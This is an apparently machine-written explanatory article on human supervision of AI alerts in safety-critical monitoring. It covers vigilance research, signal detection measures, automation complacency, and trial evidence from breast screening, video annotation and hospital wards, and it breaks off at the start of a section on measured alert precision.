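# Human supervision of AI alerts in safety-critical monitoring: detection, response time and complacency

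## What does a person who supervises alerts do, and how is the work scored?

In human supervision of AI alerts, a person and an automated system share the work of watching for rare dangerous events. The system analyses every case, or every stretch of time, and raises an alert when it finds signs of an event, such as a weapon in a bag, a tumour in a scan or a failing pump. The person, usually called the operator by researchers, decides how to respond to the alert. Hospitals, airports, control rooms and security operations centres all work this way.

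A nurse on a ward with monitored patients is one example of a person who supervises alerts. Sensors track each patient's heart rhythm, breathing and blood oxygen, and the monitor sounds an alarm when a reading looks dangerous. The nurse can examine the patient, call a doctor, or silence the alarm because a sensor has slipped off a finger. An alarm caused by a slipped sensor is a false alert, which is an alert with no event behind it. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) cites a figure of up to 350 alarms per bed per day in intensive care. When the monitor is quiet, the nurse can check on the patient anyway or get on with other work. If the patient is deteriorating and no alarm has sounded, this is a system miss, and only the nurse's own checking will catch it.

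An airport screener faces the same choices at a faster pace. Each bag appears as an X-ray image, and software may draw a box around an object that resembles an explosive or a weapon. The screener clears the bag or sends it for a hand search. If there is no box, the screener decides how long to keep looking.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes human oversight of AI as monitoring a system's operation and output, and intervening when something looks wrong. To intervene, a person needs both the understanding to recognise a problem and the power to act on it. The nurse and the screener oversee their systems in this way, but they are also still responsible for finding the same events themselves.

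### Why people get alerts

The traditional argument for alerts is that people cannot watch well for long. During the Second World War, trained British aircrews searching for German submarines by radar over the Bay of Biscay missed more blips as a flight went on. The psychologist Norman Mackworth took up the problem for the Royal Air Force in 1943, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. Shalev, in *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking*, describes the task he built, in which a six-inch pointer moved around a blank white face one step a second. Participants only had to report when the pointer skipped a step, which happened 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once in every hundred movements.

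Participants began to miss many more skips after the first half hour, and their performance stayed low for the rest of a two-hour session. A half-hour break restored it. In one version, participants also waited for a telephone message. Waiting made them somewhat less accurate, but when the message to try harder arrived, detection rose sharply. In another version, a second display showed an aircraft entering a danger zone, and participants were briefed to expect more signals there, but this made no difference.

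Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. Shalev describes it as drastic, but the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter on the work of tank crews, puts the loss in Mackworth's experiments at about 10 percent after 30 minutes, with a slower decline after that. In many later laboratory tasks, the decline was complete within 20 to 35 minutes. Its cause is still unsettled. According to overload theories, which *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* summarises, performance falls because watching is stressful and uses up mental resources, while according to underload theories it falls because watching is monotonous. In *The vigilance decrement*, a review of about 75 years of research, Klein and Feltmate (2025) doubt that any single explanation will cover all the data.

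It is much less certain that the decrement affects professionals at work. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, found only four earlier studies in real workplaces. Their own study covers the mammograms of 1,069,566 women in England, with two experts reading each woman's images independently. The experts' detection of cancer did not fall as they read up to 200 women's images without a 20-minute break, which took most of them more than two hours. The share of women they called back for further tests fell from 4.66 to 3.24 percent, because they wrongly suspected cancer less often. They also got faster, from an average of 74 seconds per woman to 55. The data are observational, and the experts set their own pace and chose their own breaks. But in one arm of the trial that supplied the data, the second expert read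 each batch in the opposite order to the first, and both showed the same trends, so the trends are unlikely to be due to easier cases coming last.

EU rules limit baggage screeners to 20 minutes of continuous image review, after which they take a ten-minute break or change task. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023), in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, tested longer sessions over four months. CASRA (2023), a security-screening research organisation, concluded that sessions of 30 to 40 minutes seem feasible if screeners can stop early when their concentration fades.

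The fatigue argument therefore looks strongest where signals are brief and the operator cannot control the pace, which is more true of the nurse's monitor than of the mammogram or the X-ray image. Another argument for alerts does not depend on a long shift. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reviews experiments in which people searched for targets that appeared in, for example, 2 percent or 50 percent of images. When targets were rare, people found a smaller share of them, looked at fewer objects in each image and decided sooner that nothing was there. An alert can counter this by giving the operator a reason to look again and a place to look. Alerts can also help when there is too much for one person to watch, since no nurse can watch eight monitors at once.

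### Hits, misses and the measures that come from them

Each judgement has one of four outcomes, which *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) sets out for vigilance research. Reporting an event that is present is a hit, and failing to report it is a miss. Reporting an event when there is none is a false alarm, and correctly reporting nothing is a correct rejection. The same outcomes apply to the alert system. Below, a person's false alarm is called a false report, and the system's is called a false alert.

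An invented example makes the arithmetic easier to follow. A watch covers 10,000 intervals, and 100 of them contain an event. The base rate, meaning how often events occur among the cases or intervals monitored, is 1 percent. That matches Mackworth's clock and comes close to the English mammography study, where screening found cancer in 0.82 percent of the women. An operator without alerts finds 70 of the 100 events and makes 99 false reports. Three measures describe how useful those reports are:

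- Recall, the share of real events that the operator detects, is hits / (hits + misses) = 70 / 100 = 0.70.
- Precision, the share of reports that are correct, is hits / (hits + false reports) = 70 / 169 = 0.41.
- F1, the harmonic mean of recall and precision, is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.52.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. If events occurred in 1% of intervals, an operator who reported an event in every interval would have a recall of 1, a precision of 0.01 and an F1 of only 0.02. Precision and F1 also change with the base rate, even when the operator's ability stays the same.

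Signal detection theory offers a way to describe that ability separately. It assumes that every interval gives the operator some amount of evidence for an event. Intervals with events give more evidence on average, but the two kinds overlap, because an innocent object can look like a weapon and a real weapon can lie at an awkward angle. The operator reports an event whenever the evidence exceeds a certain level, the criterion. The distance between the average evidence with an event and the average without one, in standard deviations, is d′ (d-prime), which measures how well the operator tells events from non-events. If both kinds of evidence follow normal distributions of equal width, two formulas recover these quantities from the results:

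- d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)
- criterion c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The hit rate is the same as recall. The false-alarm rate is the share of event-free intervals in which the operator reports an event, here 99 / 9,900 = 0.01. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.70) is about 0.52 and z(0.01) is about −2.33. The unassisted operator has a d′ of about 2.85 and a criterion of about 0.90. A positive criterion means the operator leans towards reporting no event.

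The distinction matters because recall can fall through either a stricter criterion or a loss of d′, and vigilance researchers have argued since 1963 about which is responsible. Klein and Feltmate recount that Broadbent and Gregory attributed the effect of time on watch to a stricter criterion that year, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor, using a different task, found a loss of d′. Parasuraman later concluded that d′ falls only when stimuli arrive quickly and the observer has to compare each one with a standard held in memory. In 1995 See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions and found losses of d′ across a much wider range of tasks.

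Thomson and colleagues have since objected that many of these losses may be artefacts, and the invented operator shows how. If d′ stays at 2.85 but the operator becomes more cautious, so that recall drops from 0.70 to 0.50, the false-alarm rate should drop from 1 percent to about 0.2 percent. Over 9,900 event-free intervals, false alarms would fall from 99 to about 22, an easily visible change. Over 100 such intervals, the expected number would fall from one to about 0.2, and an experimenter may well count none in either period. The calculation would then show a loss of d′ that did not happen, because recall fell while the false-alarm rate appeared unchanged.

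Klein and Feltmate accept that such artefacts occur but think they do not justify rejecting every reported loss of d′. They also suggest a third possibility, that the observer has stopped looking for a while. The stricter criterion is better established than the loss of d′. A plausible explanation is that people begin a watch expecting too many events and report fewer as they learn how rare events are. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues interpret their mammography results similarly, as a change in the experts' willingness to call women back without a matching change in d′. Researchers also score response time for events that develop over time, such as a patient's deterioration, because a correct report can come too late.

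### Responding to an alert and to its absence

These measures score what the operator reports. Two other terms, compliance and reliance, describe how the operator uses the system. Compliance means doing what an alert advises, as when the nurse goes to the bed. Reliance means taking the absence of an alert as a sign that nothing is wrong, as when the screener clears a bag because the software drew no box. An operator can do a lot of one and little of the other.

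Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than is warranted, and so missing its failures or noticing them late. Experimenters have produced it in the laboratory since the 1990s. Automation bias means following an automated cue instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself. A screener shows automation bias by sending a bag for search only because of the box, when the image plainly shows a hairdryer. Complacency is harder to establish from a single case, because an operator who checks as often as the system's record justifies will still sometimes miss something.

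### The same watch with alerts

Suppose the operator in the example now has an alert system. On its own, the system flags 90 of the 100 events and raises 495 false alerts. With its help, the operator finds 84 events and makes 53 false reports. These last two figures describe the joint performance, which is the detection performance of the operator and the system together.

| | Events found | False reports or alerts | Recall | Precision | F1 | d′ |
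|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator without alerts | 70 | 99 | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.52 | 2.85 |
| Alert system alone | 90 | 495 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 2.93 |
| Operator with alerts | 84 | 53 | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 3.55 |

The system distinguishes events from non-events slightly better than the unassisted operator does, but its F1 is half as high. Its criterion is much lower, about 0.18 against 0.90, so it raises alerts on weaker evidence and produces five times as many false reports. The assisted operator makes only 53 false reports, so even if all of them began as false alerts, the operator rejected the other 442. The assisted operator does better than both the unassisted operator and the system on every measure except recall, where the system leads because it flags 90 events and the assisted operator finds 84.

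The totals conceal a loss, which appears when the events are divided according to what the system did.

| | Events | Found without alerts | Found with alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| System raised an alert | 90 | 64 | 81 |
| System miss | 10 | 6 | 3 |
| All events | 100 | 70 | 84 |

Alerts helped the operator find 17 more of the events that the system flagged. But the operator found three fewer of the ten events that the system missed, so recall on those fell from 60 to 30 percent. This could happen because events are rare in intervals without an alert. The system raised 585 alerts, which left 9,415 intervals without one. These contained ten events, or about one per 940 intervals, so an operator who searches them as carefully as before will nearly always find nothing.

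If the operator's recall in each group stayed at these levels, alerts would increase the total number of events found as long as the system missed less than about 39 percent of events. If it missed more than that, the same operator would find more events without alerts.

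## Do professionals find more when alerts assist them?

The best evidence comes from breast screening, where radiologists do find more cancers with AI assistance. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, radiologists working with AI found 29 percent more cancers than radiologists working in pairs without it. Older alert software for the same task had brought no such gain. Outside medical imaging, the evidence is thinner, consisting mainly of one large study of video annotators, a few surveillance experiments, and a hospital trial that measured patient outcomes rather than what staff noticed.

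### How breast screening counts its results

In breast screening, the recall rate is the share of screened women whom radiologists ask back for further tests. We call this the call-back rate below and use "recall" only in its earlier sense.

The cancer detection rate is the number of cancers found per 1,000 women screened, and it equals recall multiplied by the base rate. If 8 in every 1,000 women have cancer and radiologists find 6 of the 8, recall is 0.75 and the detection rate is 6 per 1,000. In a population with twice as much cancer, the same radiologists would find 12 per 1,000 with the same recall. Detection rates from different countries or age groups are therefore a poor guide to recall. They are more informative within a randomised trial, because random allocation gives both groups roughly the same base rate, so a higher detection rate implies higher recall. Precision is simpler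 to obtain, because it is the detection rate divided by the call-back rate. Screening papers report it as the "positive predictive value of recall", where "recall" means call-back.

To calculate recall, researchers need to know how many cancers screening missed, which nobody knows at the time of screening. They estimate it from interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Radiologists overlooked some of these cancers on the images, but others grew afterwards and no reader could have found them. Screening misses many cancers even with two readers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites figures of 69.9 to 71.7 percent for the share of cancers that German screening detected between 2011 and 2016.

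### The first generation of mammography alerts

In 1998, the US Food and Drug Administration approved computer-aided detection software, which marks suspicious spots on mammograms for radiologists to check. Medicare and Medicaid, the public health insurance programmes, were paying for it by 2002, and by 2008 radiologists used it for 74 percent of mammograms, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*. But Fenton and colleagues, who observed community clinics between 1998 and 2002, found that radiologists read mammograms less accurately overall when they used the software. A 2011 study linked it to more call-backs, with no increase in the share of cancers found.

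An early reader test suggests that computer marks help radiologists find more cancers but also lead them to call back more women without cancer. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 sets of mammograms with and without the software. Thirty-one sets came from women later found to have an interval cancer, and these were deliberately difficult cases. The software marked the cancer in 16 of the 31, but it also marked 73 of the 89 sets without cancer. With the marks in view, the radiologists identified cancer in 42.1 percent of the readings where it was present, up from 32.2 percent. They also wanted to call back 23.9 percent of the women without cancer, up from 16.9 percent.

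For the pooled readings, d′ works out to about 0.49 without the software and 0.51 with it, so the radiologists barely improved at telling cancers from harmless findings. Recall rose because they had mostly become readier to call women back. By 2008 the practical value of such software was in dispute. Muralidhar, Haygood and colleagues (2008), in *Computer-Aided Detection of Breast Cancer*, still expected it to become an important tool if designers dealt with several neglected problems.

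### The Swedish randomised trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial enrolled women at four sites in southwest Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022. The comparison group had double reading, the European standard, in which two radiologists examine each woman's images. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes how the AI group differed.

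A program called Transpara gave each woman's images a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the images that scored 10, about 7 percent of the total, and one radiologist read the rest. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious spots, but the radiologists were told to turn these marks on only after reading the images themselves. They were also told to call back women in the top 1 percent of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alert.

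Sixteen radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group's images they would read. The same people therefore worked in both groups, but they always knew which group's images they were reading. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) later reported the interval cancers in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

| | With AI | Double reading without AI |
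|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Detection rate per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women called back | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Women called back who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Precision | 30.5% | 25.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Recall | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

These figures give an F1 of about 0.44 with AI and 0.38 without, and a d′ of about 3.04 with AI and 2.82 without. Unlike the older software, the new system helped radiologists find more cancers while the number of false reports hardly changed. The radiologists also did 44.2 percent fewer readings.

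Radiologists found 29 percent more cancers with AI, but recall rose by only about 9 percent, from 73.8 to 80.5 percent. Recall rose less because its denominator, the cancers found at screening plus the interval cancers, was also larger in the AI group, at about 420 compared with 355 in the control group. Random allocation should have given both groups a similar number of cancers. Unless chance explains the gap, around 65 women in the control group had a cancer that neither screening nor symptoms revealed during the follow-up. The calculation leaves those cancers out, so it probably overstates the control group's recall.

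Some of the extra cancers found in the AI group would presumably have been found at the next screening round, so those women were simply diagnosed earlier. Others might never have caused harm, in which case finding them is overdiagnosis and leads to needless treatment. Interval cancers are the clearest cases of screening failing to catch a cancer in time, and the AI group had about 11 fewer of them. The ratio between the groups was 0.88, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial set out to rule out an increase of 20 percent or more and did so, but a difference of this size could easily be due to chance. There is strong evidence that radiologists found more cancers with AI, but the evidence that finding them spared women a later cancer is still weak.

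The types of additional cancer found are mildly encouraging. Of the 76 additional cancers, 53 were invasive, and most of the increase was in small tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes. The other 23 were in situ, meaning the abnormal cells had not spread into surrounding tissue. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in low-grade in situ cancers, which are the most likely to be harmless. Gommers and colleagues counted fewer invasive interval cancers with AI (75 against 89) and fewer interval cancers larger than 20 millimetres (38 against 48), but they present these counts as descriptive only.

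The AI group received the scores, the marks and the instructions together, so it is harder to tell which of them produced the gain. Hernström and colleagues intended the scores to make radiologists more suspicious of images from groups where cancer was common and less suspicious where it was rare. Despite the instruction, however, the radiologists called back only 38.9 percent of the women with the highest scores. Experience may also have mattered, since the increase in detection was 20 percent among the first 80,000 women and 29 percent in the whole trial. The researchers suggest that radiologists learned to work with the system and came to trust it more, although chance could explain the difference between the two estimates. All the results come from one screening programme with few call-backs, one AI product and one make of mammography machine.

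### The German study and other ways of using AI

MASAI mostly compared one radiologist with AI against two without it. The German PRAIM study kept two readers in both groups, so it comes closer to testing the effect of adding alerts to existing practice. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports its results for 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 sites. In this observational study, radiologists chose whether to use the AI software for each examination, and an examination counted towards the AI group if at least one of its two readers used it.

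The software labelled the least suspicious examinations, more than half of the total, as normal. It also had a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5 percent, which raised an alert only after the radiologist had read the images and judged them to be clear. The alert showed a suspicious region and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

In the AI group, 3,959 examinations met the threshold for a safety-net alert. In 1,726 of these, the alert was not displayed because the radiologist had already found the examination suspicious or for some other reason, so radiologists saw 2,233 alerts. They accepted 1,077 of them, called back 541 women, and found 204 cancers. About one in eleven of the displayed alerts led to a cancer diagnosis. Eisemann and colleagues say that screening would otherwise have missed these cancers, though in some cases the second reader might have spotted them. Nobody yet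 knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were correct. Radiologists also found 20 cancers in examinations that the software had labelled normal.

After statistical adjustment, the detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6 percent (confidence interval 5.7 to 30.8 percent). The call-back rate was almost the same, at 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without. Precision, the share of call-backs that led to a detection, was 17.9 percent with AI and 14.9 percent without.

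The adjustment changes the results considerably. In the raw data, precision was slightly lower with AI, at 14.5 percent against 15.6 percent, and the detection rates were much closer, at 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without. Radiologists could see the "normal" labels before choosing their software. Some read the normal examinations with the AI software and then switched to their usual program for the rest, partly because the AI software at first lacked a tool for enlarging all four images at once. This left more of the cancers in the group without AI. The research team had not expected this and had to change its planned analysis. The new analysis gives the most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to end up in either group. Several checks supported the result, including one that looked for an effect where there should be none. Still, the size of the gain depends on a statistical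 model, unlike MASAI's. Some members of the team also worked for Vara, the company that makes the software.

More than half of the additional cancers in PRAIM were in situ. The detection rate for in situ cancers rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000, while the rate for invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2, an increase that could be due to chance. Data on interval cancers were not yet available when the paper appeared, so PRAIM provides no estimate of recall, and overdiagnosis is a more serious concern than in MASAI.

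*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, compares MASAI with two other prospective studies. In Korea's AI-STREAM study, where one radiologist reads each examination, the detection rate was 5.70 per 1,000 with AI support and 5.01 without, with no significant change in call-backs. This is the most direct comparison of a single reader with and without alerts. In Sweden's ScreenTrustCAD study, AI replaced one of the two radiologists, and detection was about the same (a ratio of 1.04). Pooling the three studies gives a ratio of 1.13, with a wide confidence interval (0.83 to 1.55). The review advises against using that figure because the studies were designed to answer different questions.

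*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that AI-assisted reading in Denmark's national programme also raised detection, from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000, and precision, from 22.6 to 33.6 percent, while radiologists' workload fell by a third.

### Colonoscopy

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical work, names breast screening and colonoscopy as the areas with the strongest evidence that alerts help people find abnormalities in images. Alerts have been tested in randomised trials in both. In an AI-assisted colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the bowel while software analyses the live video and draws a box around anything that resembles a polyp. The doctor must decide within moments whether to stop and look more closely.

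The usual measure in these trials is the adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a polyp that can turn into cancer. Like the cancer detection rate, it depends on the base rate as well as on recall. Its own weakness is that a doctor who finds one adenoma and misses two more in the same patient scores as well as one who finds all three. The rate also reflects how thoroughly the doctor moves the camera, because software cannot flag a polyp that never comes into view. Colonoscopy has also become the main setting for research on whether doctors lose skill after working with alerts.

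### Video

In the largest study of alerts for video, *Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task*, Xu, Lien and Höllerer (2023) had 78 professional annotators mark faces in 30-second clips of 900 frames each. Companies have to blur every face before they share footage of people, and recall matters most in this task because a face missed in a single frame can reveal someone's identity. The annotators worked for a total of 3,466 hours in three groups of 26. The first group worked without AI. The second received boxes from a high-precision system, which kept only detections with a confidence of at least 80 percent. The third received boxes from a high-recall system, which started from every detection with a confidence of at least 1 percent and then removed duplicates and very brief detections.

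| | No AI | High-precision AI | High-recall AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 of the AI alone | – | 93.4% | 90.9% |
| F1 of the annotators | 94.5% | 96.9% | 96.8% |
| Hours per clip | 1.05 | 0.91 | 0.73 |

Both the high-recall and the high-precision AI helped annotators, with no clear difference in F1 between the two. Annotators using the high-recall system had significantly higher recall and needed 20 percent less time than those using the high-precision system. The high-recall system also improved recall among less experienced annotators, while the high-precision system clearly improved it only among veterans.

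Xu and colleagues explain this by the amount of work needed to correct each kind of error. An annotator can delete a false box from a whole clip with two clicks. To add a face that the system missed, the annotator must draw a box and then adjust it as the face moves from frame to frame. The high-recall system left people with more false boxes to delete but fewer missed faces to add. In clips with about one face at a time, where manual work was already quick, none of the groups was significantly faster than the others.

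All the annotators then marked 12 more clips without AI. Former users of the high-recall system worked as fast as annotators who had never had AI. Former users of the high-precision system were slower than both groups, mainly because of the less experienced annotators among them. They also had lower recall than the former high-recall users, mainly because of the veterans. Xu and colleagues suggest that after two to three weeks with a system that missed more faces, these annotators had come to accept its output as good enough. Another possibility is that the high-precision system was awkward to work with. It used a standard program for following faces between frames, while the research team had built the other system's program for human annotators. The two systems therefore differed in more than their confidence thresholds, which weakens any conclusion about precision and recall alone.

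The study also differs from most monitoring work because faces are common in these clips, the annotators could take as long as they needed, and most of the boxes were correct. The correct answers came from the participants' own combined annotations and a final check by an expert, so a face that nearly everyone overlooked could have been left out of the count.

Surveillance is closer to watching for rare events. Rogowitz, Topkara and colleagues (2015), in *Perceptual evaluation of visual alerts in surveillance videos*, simulated two alert systems. One flagged every event but raised many false alerts, and the other flagged 70 percent of events and raised fewer. People responded to more events when an alert marked them, but in their first session with alerts they also made almost twice as many false reports as without them. By the later sessions, which a single-session study would have missed,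 they had learned to disregard the false alerts, and their precision was highest with the system that flagged everything.

Ameen, Stone and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Security Systems*, also found that training changes the effect of alerts. AI assistance made both trained and untrained participants faster and increased their hits, but it led only the untrained participants to make more mistakes.

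Evidence from working control rooms is scarce, partly because critical incidents are rare. In *Gaze-aware support for security surveillance*, Marois, Lafond and Tremblay (2026) cite an estimate that a surveillance operator at a local police station meets one every four days. At that rate, a researcher would need months of observation to collect enough incidents for a comparison. In their own study, at the operations centre of Quebec City Airport, four operators used a headset that tracked their gaze and alerted them to neglected cameras, while six worked as usual. Security rules prevented the researchers from interfering with the work, and they collected ratings of usefulness and workload instead of measuring detection. In an earlier simulation with the same tool, participants spent less time on visual search but detected no more incidents. This may be partly because the tool alerts operators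 to cameras they have neglected, not to incidents.

### Hospital wards

The CONCERN Early Warning System alerts care teams when a patient's condition is getting worse. Nurses often sense trouble before the vital signs change, and check the patient more often. CONCERN analyses the timing and frequency of these checks in the patient's records and gives the whole care team a risk score every hour. Researchers led by Columbia University tested it for a year with more than 60,000 patients, randomly assigning groups of patients, rather than individuals, to the system or to usual care.

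*Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, Columbia University Irving Medical Center's announcement of the results, reports that the risk of death was more than 35 percent lower with CONCERN. Hospital stays were over half a day shorter on average, the risk of sepsis was 7.5 percent lower, and patients were about 25 percent more likely to move to intensive care. The announcement gives only relative changes in risk, so readers can't tell from it how many deaths the system may have prevented.

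These outcomes matter more to patients than any detection score, and MASAI has no comparable results on deaths. They can show that a hospital does better with the system, but not that nurses or doctors recognised a larger share of deteriorating patients, because nobody counted the patients whom staff overlooked or the alerts that proved false. The additional transfers to intensive care could mean that doctors recognised more emergencies, acted sooner on the same ones, or became readier to transfer patients in general. According to the announcement, CONCERN also identified deterioration nearly two days earlier than traditional methods, but that figure describes when the warning came, not how quickly anyone acted on it. The score is based on nurses' behaviour, so they have often noticed the problem before the warning. The benefit may come largely from making their concern visible to colleagues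 who can act on it.

### More events found, or less work?

Alerts can help people find more events, reduce the work of finding them, or do both. They did both in MASAI and the annotator study, and mainly saved labour in ScreenTrustCAD. PRAIM and AI-STREAM point to higher recall, but PRAIM saved no readings because two radiologists still read every examination. Eisemann and colleagues calculate that radiologists could have skipped the 56.7 percent of examinations labelled normal and still found more cancers than the control group, but no one in the study worked that way.

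| Study | Comparator | Events found, with alerts v without | Precision, with alerts v without | Type of result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* | Same radiologists without marks | Recall 42.1% v 32.2% | About 38% v 40% | Higher recall, with more false reports |
| MASAI: Hernström and colleagues, Gommers and colleagues | Two radiologists | Recall 80.5% v 73.8% | 30.5% v 25.5% | Higher recall and 44.2% fewer readings |
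| PRAIM: Eisemann and colleagues | Two radiologists | 6.7 v 5.7 per 1,000 (adjusted) | 17.9% v 14.9% (adjusted) | Probably higher recall |
| AI-STREAM, in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* | One radiologist | 5.70 v 5.01 per 1,000 | No significant change in call-backs | Probably higher recall |
| ScreenTrustCAD, in the same review | Two radiologists | Ratio of 1.04 | Not given | Less labour |
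| Xu and colleagues | Annotators without AI | F1 about 97% v 94.5%, with higher recall | Not given separately | Higher recall and 13 to 30% less time |
| Rogowitz and colleagues | No alerts | More responses to events with an alert | Highest with the most sensitive alerts, after practice | Suggests higher recall |
| Ameen and colleagues | No AI | More hits | More mistakes, but only by untrained people | Higher recall and faster responses |
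| CONCERN: Columbia University Irving Medical Center | Usual care | Not measured | Not measured | Better patient outcomes |

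## Why are many alerts false, and how do false alerts change behaviour?

When events are rare, even an accurate alert system raises mostly false alerts, because harmless intervals far outnumber dangerous ones. In the invented watch of 10,000 intervals, the system wrongly flags only 5 percent of the intervals without an event, but there are so many of them that 85 percent of its alerts are false.

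### How rare events lower precision

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the precision of an alert from three quantities:

precision = (recall × base rate) / [recall × base rate + false-alert rate × (1 − base rate)]

The false-alert rate is the share of event-free intervals in which the system raises an alert. Precision is the share of intervals with an alert that also contain an event. With a recall of 0.90, a base rate of 0.01 and a false-alert rate of 0.05, precision is 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0495), or 15 percent. If only 10 events occur in the 10,000 intervals, the base rate is 0.001 and precision falls to 0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.04995), or 1.8 percent. Recall and the false-alert rate are unchanged, but the system now raises about 500 false alerts along with nine true ones.

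Written as odds, the rule separates what the designer controls from what the designer does not:

true alerts / false alerts = (recall / false-alert rate) × (events / non-events)

The first ratio on the right depends on the system and is 18 in the example, while the second depends on the setting and is 1 to 99. To make half of the alerts true while keeping recall at 90 percent, the designer would have to cut the false-alert rate from 5 percent to about 0.9 percent. With 10 events instead of 100, the rate would have to be about 0.09 percent.

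Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) point out in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* that the absence of an alert, by contrast, becomes a better sign that nothing is wrong as events become rarer. The share of intervals without an alert that are free of events is called the negative predictive value, and in the example it is 99.9 percent. An operator therefore learns from experience that alerts are usually false and that nothing is wrong in almost every interval without one.

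*Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) applied this reasoning to cars. Collisions are so rare that only a small proportion of warnings would precede one, even with the sensitive systems engineers had by then developed, which had high detection rates and low false-alert rates. *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (Getty, Swets and colleagues, 1995) made the same point about automated detectors in general, including very sensitive ones with very strict thresholds.

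### Why designers set thresholds low

A designer can always raise precision by making the system demand more evidence before it alerts, but the system will then miss more events. Signal detection theory gives the best compromise if the designer can say how bad each error is. The system should alert whenever the expected cost of staying silent exceeds the expected cost of alerting. Staying silent costs something only if there is an event, and alerting costs something only if there is none. Combining this with Bayes' rule gives the threshold:

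alert if P(evidence | event) / P(evidence | no event) > [(1 − base rate) / base rate] × [cost of a false alert / cost of a miss]

The left side measures how much more likely the evidence is with an event than without one. Each cost is the difference between the wrong outcome and the right one, so it includes the benefit of a correct decision. If the evidence follows two normal distributions of equal width, the best criterion is

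c = ln(right side of the inequality) / d′

The table applies this formula to the example's alert system, which has a d′ of 2.93, with 100 events in 10,000 intervals.

| A miss is as costly as | Best criterion | Events flagged | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 false alert | 1.57 | 46 | 12 | 79% |
| 10 false alerts | 0.78 | 75 | 122 | 38% |
| 58 false alerts | 0.18 | 90 | 495 | 15% |
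| 1,000 false alerts | −0.79 | 99 | 2,480 | 4% |

The third row is the system described earlier. Its setting gives a precision of only 15 percent, but it is the right setting if missing an event is 58 times as bad as raising a false alert. Many people would put the ratio higher for a hidden bomb or a cardiac arrest.

Designers of safety-related systems usually set alert thresholds very low to miss as few critical events as possible, so the system reacts to the slightest deviation from normal. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (Wiczorek and Meyer, 2019) calls this the fail-safe approach. Designers also want warnings to come early, which leads to more false alerts. *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids* (Jones) explains that an earlier collision warning gives a driver a better chance of avoiding the hazard, but more of the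 warnings will turn out to be unnecessary because the hazard has gone away by itself.

The fail-safe approach can depart from the formula in two ways. First, it may not adjust for the base rate. If events become ten times rarer and the costs stay the same, the best criterion in the example rises from 0.18 to 0.97. The system would then flag about seven of the ten events and raise about 74 false alerts. A designer who insists on a recall of 90 percent gets about 500 false alerts instead. Second, the formula treats the cost of a false alert as fixed. The time lost to a wasted walk to a patient's bed or a needless hand search is easy to estimate. But if false alerts also make people less willing to answer the true ones, the cost of each is greater than the time it wastes, and the best threshold is stricter than a calculation based on wasted time would suggest. How much stricter depends on how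 operators respond to false alerts.

### Measured precision in medicine and air traffic control

In medicine, a recent example is the safety-net alerts in the German breast-screening study PRAIM, at least 9 percent of which were correct.

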